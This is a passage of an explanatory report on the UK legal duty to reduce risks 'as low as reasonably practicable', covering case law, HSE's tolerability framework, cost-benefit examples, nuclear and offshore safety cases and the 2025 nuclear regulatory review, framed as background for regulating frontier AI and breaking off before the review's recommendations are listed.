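# The ALARP principle in UK safety law and what its record suggests for frontier AI

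## What "reasonably practicable" means in law

UK safety law requires employers and others whose work creates risks to reduce those risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The UK's long experience with this duty can help show whether it could work for developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 repeatedly uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which lawyers shorten to SFAIRP. Engineers and inspectors more often talk about getting a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. Its guide for new staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*, treats the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal documents. The person or company that the law requires to control a risk is called the dutyholder.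 Dutyholders at nuclear sites answer to a separate regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

The phrase "reasonably practicable" is much older than the 1974 Act. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, recounts that Parliament began setting safety duties for particular industries in the late nineteenth century. A few of these duties were absolute, and some required every "practicable" precaution, which courts came to read as everything physically feasible, whatever the cost. More often Parliament wrote "reasonably practicable", and the courts had to decide which precautions the word "reasonably" allowed employers to omit.

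Lord Atkin gave an early interpretation of "reasonably practicable" in Coltness Iron v Sharp (1938). An engineer had taken the guard off a mine machine for a few minutes to test a repair, and another worker put his hand in it. Atkin thought the time, trouble and expense of any other protection would have been disproportionate to such a brief danger. He spoke only for himself, but the Court of Appeal built on his reasoning in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), which regulators still cite.

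### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a slippery mass that does not bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree, and no inspection would have found it.

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless he could prove that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board, which had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident, argued that there had been no sign that this stretch of road was dangerous. If the law required timber supports here, the Board said, it would require them along every road in every mine, including the safe ones, which would be an impossible burden. The trial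 judge agreed with the Board. The claimant's lawyers argued that the court should not even hear evidence about cost.

In 1949 the Court of Appeal rejected both positions. All three judges accepted that cost could provide a defence but found that the Board had not made one out. The road was only 400 yards long, and the Board had already supported about half of it. Gilles notes that the Board offered no evidence of what the rest would have cost. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case note from an advice organisation for adult social care, the Board's officials had never asked themselves whether supporting the road was reasonably practicable. The Board lost because it had not made that assessment, and the court did not find that timbering every road in Britain would have been worth the money.

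The judges disagreed about how much of the Board's operations the comparison of risk and cost should cover. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where Edwards died. Lord Justice Tucker also started with that road but would have considered the owner's obligations as a whole, and he suggested that the Board could have defended itself by showing a plan that put the most urgent roads first. Lord Justice Asquith thought the comparison should cover all the mines, because nobody could predict where a glassy slant would turn up. The scope matters because a precaution that looks cheap for one road can look ruinously expensive when a company must repeat it wherever the same unseen defect might exist.

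### The parts of the test

Under Asquith's formula, the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it. They may leave the precaution out only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

The owner must make the computation before any accident, using what the owner knew or should have known at the time. A claimant cannot rely on hindsight, and an owner who never considered the matter starts from a weak position.

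Risk means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, ONR's guide for inspectors (October 2025 edition), adds that a reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm is enough, even if nobody has been harmed, if the dutyholder can control or influence that possibility.

Sacrifice covers money, time and trouble. A power station's operator may count both the price of a safety device and the profit lost by shutting down to fit it. If the station was going to shut down anyway, ONR lets the operator count only the profit lost on the extra days.

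HSE tells its staff that the dutyholder should adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, so a measure can be compulsory even when its benefit is smaller than the sacrifice. In HSE's deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Most real decisions fall between these, and HSE concedes that no simple formula will settle them.

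The owner, not the injured worker, has to prove that the cost of a precaution was grossly disproportionate to the risk. That rule decided Edwards, because the Board gave no evidence of costs.

### When the mine owner won

Marshall v Gotham (1954) arose from a similar accident, in which a large piece of roof fell on a gypsum miner and killed him. The regulation in force required the company to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable (ICLR, *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents*, 1954). The company normally tapped the roof with a long-handled hammer and brought down anything that sounded loose. Tapping could not reveal "slickenside", a rare flaw in which a slab separates without leaving a gap.

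This time the court had evidence to weigh. Shoring up the whole roof would have cost too much for the mine to stay open. After the accident the company started using hydraulic props near the place where the miner died, and the trial judge held that it should have done so earlier. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed. Lord Reid reasoned that slickenside was no more likely there than anywhere else, so a duty to prop there would have been a duty to prop throughout the mine. The danger was very rare, and the company had met no slickenside for twenty years. The expense would have been considerable, though "not prohibitive". The props would have been far from complete protection, and they might have given the miners a false sense of security.

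So the sacrifice does not have to be crippling. A dutyholder can also win by showing that the precaution would achieve little, as the company did here. One judge, Lord Keith, agreed with the result but objected to measuring an employer's liability solely by the proportion between risk and sacrifice, though his objection did not gain wide support.

The same sort of weighing can, in principle, require a dutyholder to stop work. Gilles discusses Latimer v AEC (1953), an ordinary negligence claim in which the House of Lords considered this. A storm had flooded a fifteen-acre factory and left an oily film on the floor. The employer spread all the sawdust it had, about three tons, but could not cover everything, and a man on the night shift slipped and crushed his ankle. Lord Tucker accepted that an employer would have to close the factory if the danger were grave enough, but he found no evidence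 that this floor was that dangerous.

None of these judges used a figure for the value of a life or a ratio of cost to benefit; regulators introduced these later. Gilles describes English judges as balancing "intuitively, qualitatively, verbally", which leaves room for good judgement and also for arbitrary results.

### A general criminal duty

Until the 1970s the duty applied industry by industry. In 1972 a committee chaired by Lord Robens reported that Britain had too many detailed safety rules, and that they encouraged people to see safety as the inspectors' job. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 sets broad goals and leaves dutyholders to choose how to meet them. The nuclear sector's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* states the principle that "those who create risks are responsible for managing them".

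Section 2 of the Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 extends protection to people outside the workforce whom the employer's activities may affect, such as visitors and neighbours. Breaching either section is a crime even if nobody is hurt.

Section 40 applies the burden of proof from the old mining cases to criminal trials. Prosecutors must still show that the employer failed to ensure safety. The employer must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This is unusual in English criminal law, which normally requires the prosecution to prove the whole case. The practical reason is that the employer knows its own plant, its costs and the options it turned down.

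Goals give companies freedom to innovate, but HSE admits that they also require companies and inspectors to exercise judgement, which can be hard.

The European Commission thought the duty gave employers too much freedom. A 1989 directive required employers in every member state to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and allowed exceptions only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. In case C-127/05, the Commission argued that the British wording added another exception, because an employer could plead that safety cost too much. While the case was pending, an article from ETUI-REHS, the European trade unions' research institute, called the UK's main arguments red herrings. The article cited a case in which the court cleared an employer because workers had ignored their instructions, without asking why the workers had done so.

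The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's action in June 2007. The judges held that the directive obliged employers to provide a safe workplace but did not make them liable for every accident regardless of fault. The Commission also had to prove that the British clause cut the duty below what the directive required, and it failed to do so. This was a narrow win for Britain, because the Court did not recommend weighing safety against cost.

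### Whether the disproportion must be "gross"

Sixty years of guidance rest on Asquith's word "gross", which has weaker legal support than the guidance suggests. In Edwards, Tucker said only that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows, and Singleton relied on Lord Atkin's words, which did not include "gross". In Marshall, Lord Reid endorsed Asquith's approach, while Lord Oaksey asked simply whether the precautions were "disproportionate".

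The UK Supreme Court returned to the question in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). According to the court's press summary, Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory, where average noise of between 85 and 90 decibels from 1971 to 1989 damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice recommended a limit of 90 decibels. She sued for negligence and under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable".

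Mrs Baker lost at trial, won in the Court of Appeal and lost again in the Supreme Court by three to two. The majority (Lords Mance, Dyson and Saville) held that "safe" means safe by the knowledge and standards of the day, and that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. Lords Kerr and Clarke dissented because they thought that by 1976 employers should have known that lower noise levels could injure some workers, and that ear protection would have reduced the danger at modest expense. O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, counts five of the nine judges across the three courts on Mrs Baker's side.

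In passing, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". He said the employer need only show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. O'Leary reads the majority as still requiring some disproportion between the risk and the measures, though not gross disproportion. The dissenters said the disproportion had to be gross. All five judges agreed that the employer carries the burden of proof.

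Lawyers differ over how far this remark changes the law. English courts must follow the reasoning that a higher court needed to reach its decision, but they may depart from comments made in passing. The majority decided Baker on the standards of the day and the status of the code, and the Court did not mention the size of any disproportion in its own summary of its reasons. This suggests that the remark was made in passing, though it still carries weight because it comes from the lead judgment of the country's highest court.

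Some also point out that Baker was a civil claim. SHP Online, a trade publication for safety professionals, reported one speaker as saying that the test is proportionality in civil cases and gross disproportion in criminal ones. This division is convenient but not obvious, because the section of the Factories Act at issue in Baker could support a prosecution as well as a claim for damages, and it is odd for the same words to mean two things depending on who brings the case.

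Regulators have not changed their approach. ONR still tells inspectors that a dutyholder has met the duty only when further sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate, citing Edwards and later rulings as authority. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) relies on Lord Mance's remark in welcoming a government taskforce's proposal to replace the test by legislation. Nail's own law firm had argued for that change. There would be little need to legislate if the remark had already settled the law.

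Suppose a safety measure would cost a company £2 million and prevent harm worth £1 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the gross disproportion test, the company must show that paying double is grossly disproportionate. This becomes harder as the underlying risk grows, and for a serious danger the company will probably have to pay. On Lord Mance's approach, it need only show that the cost is disproportionate, and a ratio of two to one gives it a much better chance of doing so. The law sets no fixed ratio for either test, although regulators have used rough "disproportion factors" as a guide.

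ONR ignores a dutyholder's ability to pay and holds every dutyholder to the same standard, whatever its size or resources. Lord Justice Denning took a similar view in a 1951 negligence case about window cleaners, saying that employers who could not afford adequate safeguards should not ask people to do the work at all. However, ONR sometimes lets a company that lacks the means to do everything at once raise this as part of the "time" or "trouble" of a measure, which may affect the order in which it makes improvements.

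## How HSE decides whether a risk is tolerable

The courts told dutyholders to weigh risk against sacrifice, but did not say how much risk was too much or how to compare a small chance of many deaths with a sum of money. HSE's answers grew out of a public inquiry into a nuclear power station.

### From Sizewell B to R2P2

Sir Frank Layfield led the inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. In his 1986 report he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate from such stations. He thought public opinion should underlie these judgements, but that the public had too little information to form one. Many experts disagreed. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) recalls that some thought the figures too difficult for most people, while others thought discussing them would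 only provoke objections.

HSE published the first version in February 1988 and invited comments. A second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, examined the document closely and broadly accepted its account of the risks. HSE revised it in 1992, when regulators were already applying the same approach to other major industrial hazards. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), usually called R2P2, extended the framework to the full range of risks under the Health and Safety at Work Act.

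HSE has consistently distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk put up with it for some benefit and expect somebody to keep it under control and reduce it further where possible, whereas people who accept it are willing to take it more or less as it is.

R2P2 explains how HSE makes its own decisions, including those about new regulations. HSE did not write it as guidance for dutyholders, although many companies have borrowed its framework.

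### The three regions

The tolerability of risk framework divides risks into three regions. For risks of death, R2P2 gives rough boundaries between them.

| Region | Annual risk of death to an individual | What the dutyholder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
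| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Assess the risk, take every reasonably practicable measure and review the position periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk under control and take any further reasonably practicable measures |

The limit for workers roughly matches the risk that HSE reported in 1992 for the most exposed groups in dangerous industries such as mining. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because it covers people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". One in a million was about the yearly risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home.

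HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 agricultural workers and 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work, so the average risk even in these industries was far below the limit. For most dutyholders, the ALARP duty therefore matters much more than the upper limit.

The limits are not statutory, and HSE calls them "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". Keeping workers' risk at 1 in 2,000 does not by itself satisfy the law, and a company whose risks are below one in a million must still take a cheap and useful precaution. According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), inspectors may decide not to pursue a small further reduction in a broadly acceptable risk, but the company's legal duty remains.

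An average can also hide higher risks to some people. In the late 1990s the public's annual risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced a higher risk than average. HSE usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, so that employers cannot make a dangerous job look safer by, for example, replacing the workers every few months.

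R2P2 presents the framework as a combination of three approaches to regulating risk. The upper limit reflects equity, the idea that everyone is entitled to some minimum protection. Below it, HSE mainly compares the costs and benefits of further measures. In all three regions, it also considers the available technology and how others control the same hazard. HSE thought each approach inadequate alone. For example, cost-benefit analysis sets no ceiling on the risk to any one person, and a rule that always demanded the best technology would require furniture factories to be as clean as pharmaceutical ones.

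Outright bans are rare. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was so hard to control. It also bars people under 18 from certain work with lead, partly because of public concern about their exposure.

### Accidents that kill many people

A chemical plant might pose a tiny risk to each of its neighbours and still be able to kill hundreds of them at once. The risk of many deaths in a single accident is called societal risk, and HSE has a separate criterion for it. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A site at this limit would have about a 1 in 200 chance of such an accident over 25 years.

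The criterion came from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger. After improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE used that judgement as a benchmark for other sites. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit different kinds of disaster, such as a dam burst or a stadium crush.

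HSE is stricter about proposals for new housing near chemical plants. It generally advises planners to refuse a significant development where a resident's annual risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, one hundredth of the worker limit. Refusing permission costs little compared with altering a plant or moving people who already live beside it.

### Good practice comes first

An inspector who visits a factory usually starts by asking whether the company follows relevant good practice, rather than by calculating anyone's chance of death. Good practice means control measures that HSE recognises as satisfying the law in that situation. HSE develops it in discussion with employers, trade unions and specialists. It appears in government guidance, technical standards and industry agreements, and established but unwritten practice can also count.

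If prosecutors prove that a company did not follow a relevant part of an Approved Code of Practice, the court will find the company at fault unless the company can show that it complied with the law in some other way.

HSE expects companies to follow good practice whatever the estimated risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, HSE expects the guard to be there even if the machine runs only briefly. A company therefore has less room to argue that the danger lasted only a few minutes than Lord Atkin allowed in 1938.

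HSE also distinguishes good practice from best practice, and tells its staff not to enforce a higher standard just because a few ambitious companies have adopted it. An old plant does not always have to meet the standards for a new one, although its owner may have to make a partial upgrade. Standards rise as technology improves, costs fall or people learn more about a hazard.

If good practice is missing, out of date or too narrow for the hazard, the dutyholder should follow whatever does apply, look for further measures and adopt them unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Engineers can often decide this by professional judgement, because a cheap measure that greatly reduces a risk does not need an elaborate calculation to justify it.

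Cost-benefit analysis is for the harder cases, and HSE does not let a dutyholder rely on it alone or use it to undermine good practice. Where an accident could harm many people, HSE gives sound engineering more weight than claims that a failure is improbable.

### Pricing a plant explosion

HSE wrote the *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* for judging these analyses. A July 2004 draft, from the files of the UK's pipeline operators' association (UKOPA), includes a worked example of how much a company should spend to eliminate a risk. In the example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put its likelihood at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years.

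For each kind of harm, the method multiplies the number of casualties by the monetary value of preventing one, then by the annual likelihood of the explosion and the plant's lifetime in years. The value of preventing a fatality came from research on how much people would pay to reduce risk.

| Harm | Number of people | Value of preventing each case | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
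| Death | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injury | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injury | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

The explosion would cause harm worth £32.8 million, but the plant has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of exploding during its life, so the expected benefit of removing the risk is £8,200. The company then multiplies this by a disproportion factor to find the most it might have to spend:

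- With a factor of 1, the limit is £8,200, as in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.
- With a factor of 3, it is £24,600.
- With a factor of 10, it is £82,000.

A £50,000 safety system that removed the whole risk would therefore be optional at a factor of 3 and compulsory at a factor of 10. If the system halved the risk, even a factor of 10 would justify spending only £41,000. HSE thought a factor above 10 unlikely here, but the company would have to justify using a smaller one.

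The example leaves out inflation and discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits. Discounting at the 1.5% annual rate that HSE recommended for safety benefits would reduce the £8,200 to about £6,800. The values for deaths and injuries are old, and the draft marked them as provisional. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) updated the value of preventing a fatality for pipeline operators.

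Other choices matter more, such as whether to treat a saving as a lower cost or as a safety benefit. If a measure will save the company money on repairs, HSE subtracts the saving from the measure's cost. A company that counted it as a safety benefit would also multiply it by the disproportion factor, making the measure look more worthwhile.

The likelihood of the explosion matters most. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE circular for major-hazard inspectors, warns that estimates of how often accidents happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the explosion were ten times as likely as the analysts estimated, the company might have to spend £820,000.

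By the same arithmetic, HSE's example of spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is "obviously proportionate" only if the explosion is reasonably likely. If it were as unlikely as the one in the checklist, preventing the deaths would be worth about £47,000 over 25 years, and a factor of 10 would raise the spending limit only to about £470,000.

### Choosing the disproportion factor

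HSE says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what counts as gross disproportion. Its own rules of thumb come from its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, where it suggested limits on the ratio of a measure's cost to its safety benefit. The ratio was up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public it was 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high.

Under the circular for major-hazard inspectors, the factor should be at least 1, and possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable region and at least 10 at the border of the unacceptable region. Between these points, inspectors must decide the factor as a team, using professional judgement.

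### Vague words, arbitrary numbers and hidden judgements

Melchers (2001), in *On the ALARP approach to risk management*, objected that the ALARP principle's central terms lacked clear definitions and that much of the judgement in applying it happened out of public view. Defining the terms more precisely would not by itself open the decisions to scrutiny.

HSE's best reply to the charge of vagueness is relevant good practice, from which most companies can learn fairly precisely what to do. A builder can look up the standard for scaffolding without deciding what "gross" disproportion means. This reply is much weaker for a new or unusual hazard that has no agreed standard yet.

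Another objection is that the numbers show what Britain once tolerated, which is not the same as what it should tolerate. The worker limit reflects the risks of dangerous jobs in the past, and the societal criterion reflects what ministers would tolerate at Canvey Island. HSE can reply that it never meant the limits to decide cases mechanically, but companies may still use them that way. In particular, they may treat one in a million as a pass mark and stop looking for improvements.

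Economists have more reason to question the disproportion factor. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) examined how the principle relates to cost-benefit analysis in *ALARP—What does it really mean?*, and Ale, Hartford and Slater (2015) argued in *ALARP and CBA all in the same game* that the two conflict. The plant explosion shows why they might. If £8,200 already reflects what people would pay to avoid the risk, it is hard to see why the company should spend £82,000. The extra money might prevent more deaths elsewhere.

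It can be reasonable to spend more than £8,200. The risk estimate may be too low, and the neighbours may gain little from a plant that could kill them. People may also care more about one accident that kills 20 than about 20 separate deaths, which an ordinary value per fatality does not reflect. But these reasons do not show that the factor should be 10 rather than 4, and readers cannot tell from a single multiplier how much weight the analyst gave each reason.

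HSE published the framework largely to answer Layfield's complaint that the public could not see how regulators reached decisions. *Evaluation of Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (Rick, 2004), a study for HSE, found that R2P2 met its objectives for most readers, though it served some groups better than others. This is a fair defence of HSE's openness about its method. It does much less to answer critics who want to see how a particular company chose its accident frequencies and disproportion factor, because readers who understand R2P2 may still have no access to those figures.

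R2P2 recognises that people may reject a technically good assessment if they do not share the values behind its assumptions. HSE gives the example of the public controversy over the plan to sink the Brent Spar oil platform in the ocean.

In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing the ALARP guidelines it had published for inspectors in 2001 and moving the tolerability framework onto web pages with "no intent to change the principles". In mid-2026 it still described the framework and its principles as unaltered and said it continued to rely on them.

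## Safety cases in the nuclear and offshore industries

Operators of ordinary factories can answer most safety questions by following good practice. But good practice may not cover every hazard on a nuclear site or an oil platform, where one mistake could kill many people. The law therefore requires operators in these industries to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

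### How a safety case shows that a risk is ALARP

The operator works out what could go wrong, including accidents that have never happened on its site. For each hazard, it describes the controls and gives evidence that they will work, such as test results or calculations of how often a valve might fail. To show that the remaining risk is ALARP, it must also explain what other measures it could have taken and why it decided against them.

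Suppose an offshore platform has a gas compressor close to the workers' sleeping quarters. The operator could move the quarters to a separate platform, build a blast wall, or fit a valve that cuts off the gas in an emergency. If it chooses the wall and the valve, it must show that moving the quarters as well would cost grossly more than the extra safety is worth. The order in which the operator considers these options can affect the result, because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. A regulator therefore has to check the options the operator rejected as well as the ones it adopted.

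HSE must accept an offshore safety case before the installation can operate. The standard nuclear site licence also requires an adequate safety case, which ONR's inspectors assess. They can question the accident frequencies, ask about options the operator left out and press for more evidence.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, says that the people directly responsible for safety should own the safety case. They should identify what they are unsure of and allow for it with cautious assumptions, while checking that these do not combine to make the case excessively cautious. An operator that needs to run a higher risk temporarily, perhaps to repair ageing equipment, cannot justify the risk solely by its short duration. Inspectors should be wary if the operator keeps extending the period.

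The operator must review the case periodically and update it after modifications, incidents or new research. ONR warns that writing a safety case does not by itself make a site safe, because staff still have to follow the limits and procedures in it.

### Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha started a pump that the day shift had taken out of service. They did not know that its safety valve was away for maintenance and that only a loosely fitted metal plate covered the opening. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded. The fire then burst the gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms, and the escaping gas fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people. Many died from smoke in the accommodation block while they waited for helicopters that could not land.

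Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report in November 1990. He found that workers routinely departed from the permit system that should have told the night shift about the valve. Managers at Occidental, the operator, had taken the absence of complaints as a sign that the system worked. They also knew that a long gas fire could destroy the platform, but thought such a fire too unlikely to need a thorough assessment. A government inspector had visited the month before the disaster and noticed none of these problems. Cullen concluded that such inspections were too superficial to test how well a company managed safety.

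Cullen's main remedy was to make each operator demonstrate, in a safety case, that it had identified and controlled the major hazards. Large onshore chemical plants had faced a similar requirement since 1984. He also wanted to move offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to HSE. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 required operators to show that they had reduced the risks of major accidents to ALARP. Each platform also needed a refuge where workers could survive a fire long enough to escape. At first operators had to resubmit their safety cases every three years, but new regulations in 2005 replaced this with a thorough review at least every five years. In 2015 the government extended the regime to environmental damage, following a European directive prompted by the Deepwater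 Horizon disaster.

### Whether the offshore regime worked

Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because such disasters are rare. If they happened at random once every 20 years on average, there would still be about a 15% chance of going 38 years without one.

Leaks of oil and gas are more common, so they give a better picture. HSE recorded more than 100 major and significant leaks a year around 2000 and only 61 in 2008/09, but the number rose to 85 the following year. HSE also inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007. All of them needed an accepted safety case, but HSE found that maintenance of safety-critical equipment varied widely, even between platforms run by the same company.

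Death counts are harder to interpret. HSE recorded no offshore deaths in 2009/10, but a helicopter crash at the start of that year killed 16 people returning from a North Sea platform. HSE did not count them because aviation has a different regulator.

None of these figures can isolate the effect of safety cases. HSE began collecting detailed data on leaks only in October 1992, so there is no comparable record from before the reforms. The industry estimates that it spent about £1 billion on safety between the disaster and Cullen's report, including on moving emergency valves and improving escape routes. HSE then became the regulator at about the same time as safety cases were introduced, and no group of British platforms stayed under the old rules for comparison. The record is consistent with safety cases having helped, but it cannot show by how much.

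### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a pipe carrying very hot air. Modifications made decades earlier had created this dangerous layout, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have exposed it.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written it for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised all three. Almost everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE presented the work as complete, it had left 40% of the hazards open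 and another 30% unclassified.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and easy to understand, and he wanted the people who operated the equipment to write them instead of outsourcing the job. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to discourage writers from starting with the conclusion that the system was safe.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it is not. She said engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that little research had tested whether safety cases improve safety.

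Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one includes evidence against its own conclusion and goes to an independent reviewer. Both are in ONR's draft principles. Requiring contrary evidence does little to change the author's incentives, since a company that wants permission to operate still chooses what to emphasise. Independent review is a better answer, but the Nimrod had an independent adviser too. It had no outside regulator with the power to ground it, whereas offshore and nuclear operators do face regulators with similar powers.

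This makes the quality of the regulator crucial. After Deepwater Horizon, some Americans wanted to copy the British system. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, argued against this in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), partly because American regulators lacked the money and expertise to challenge oil companies' arguments. She also objected that the public could not read the safety cases. Better funding could meet her first objection. Companies can defend some secrecy on commercial or security grounds, but outsiders then cannot check whether the regulator asked hard questions.

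### ONR's numerical targets

ONR's inspectors judge nuclear safety cases partly against nine numerical targets, which ONR adapted from HSE's three regions of risk. Each target has a Basic Safety Level, which marks the edge of the unacceptable region, and a Basic Safety Objective, which marks the start of the broadly acceptable one. ONR may shut down a site that exceeds a Basic Safety Level, unless no quick improvement is reasonably practicable and the operator has a plan to reduce the risk. Once a site meets the objective, inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements, though the ALARP duty still applies.

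The objective for members of the public who live near a nuclear site comes from a short calculation. HSE treats an annual risk of death of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The standard model of radiation harm assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's risk of fatal cancer, and that the risk stays proportional to the dose however small the dose is. Dividing the risk by the harm per sievert gives the dose:

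0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year

The same model gives the risk from other doses:

| Annual dose | mSv | Implied risk of fatal cancer from one year's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit for radiation workers | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average for people in the UK, from all sources | 2.7 | About 1 in 7,400 |
| Legal limit for the public | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| ONR's objective for radiation workers | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
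| ONR's objective for the public | 0.02 | 1 in a million |

ONR did not derive all its objectives in this way. The one for radiation workers is fifty times higher than the calculation would give.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Review

In February 2025 the Prime Minister announced a taskforce to speed up nuclear projects without compromising safety. John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led it. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) made 47 recommendations and described Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given.

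Fingleton thought that HSE's framework could work well but that the nuclear industry applied it too strictly. One of his examples was the public dose objective, which is less than a hundredth of the average person's annual dose and a quarter of what a passenger receives on a transatlantic flight. Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for public doses of between 0.1 and 0.3 mSv a year.

The comparison with natural radiation shows that the permitted dose is small, but not that ONR calculated it wrongly. Under the standard model, an extra 0.02 mSv adds the same risk whatever dose a person already receives. Some scientists think the model overstates the harm from very low doses, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which supports the model, cautions against using such doses to predict deaths. The US government has signalled in an executive order that it intends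 to abandon both the model and the related rule that doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

Fingleton had better evidence that standards had risen for reasons unrelated to risk. In 2006 ONR's predecessor lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the harm from radiation had barely changed. Good practice can tighten in the same way, through what Fingleton called a ratchet. One new plant adopts an expensive feature, regulators and designers come to expect it, and the next plant has to include it or justify leaving it out.

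Fingleton's main example was Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is standard for boiling water reactors. Some ONR inspectors objected because Sizewell B, a fundamentally different design, had a lifting limit of 30 centimetres, which they regarded as relevant good practice. They raised alternatives including a second lifting system and a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long. Fingleton judged these grossly disproportionate and thought some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the dispute had taken a lot of time and money.

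The designers also added expensive filters to the same reactor's ventilation. Fingleton reported that these reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he meant the public limit of 1 mSv, the filters lowered an exposed person's annual risk by about 5 in a billion.

These cases are persuasive, but Fingleton did not publish the supporting evidence, partly to let people speak freely. They also do not show that regulation stopped the reactor from being built. Regulators approved the design in 2017, and Hitachi later abandoned its project at Wylfa, in north Wales, after failing to agree on financing.

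Another of Fingleton's examples suggests that operators can already resist excessive demands. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less stringent earthquake protection at a new facility. Fingleton found that operators often give in because they expect adding a safety measure to be less trouble than arguing with the regulator. Changing the law would help only if it made operators more willing to argue.

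Three of his recommendations would change how the ALARP duty works:

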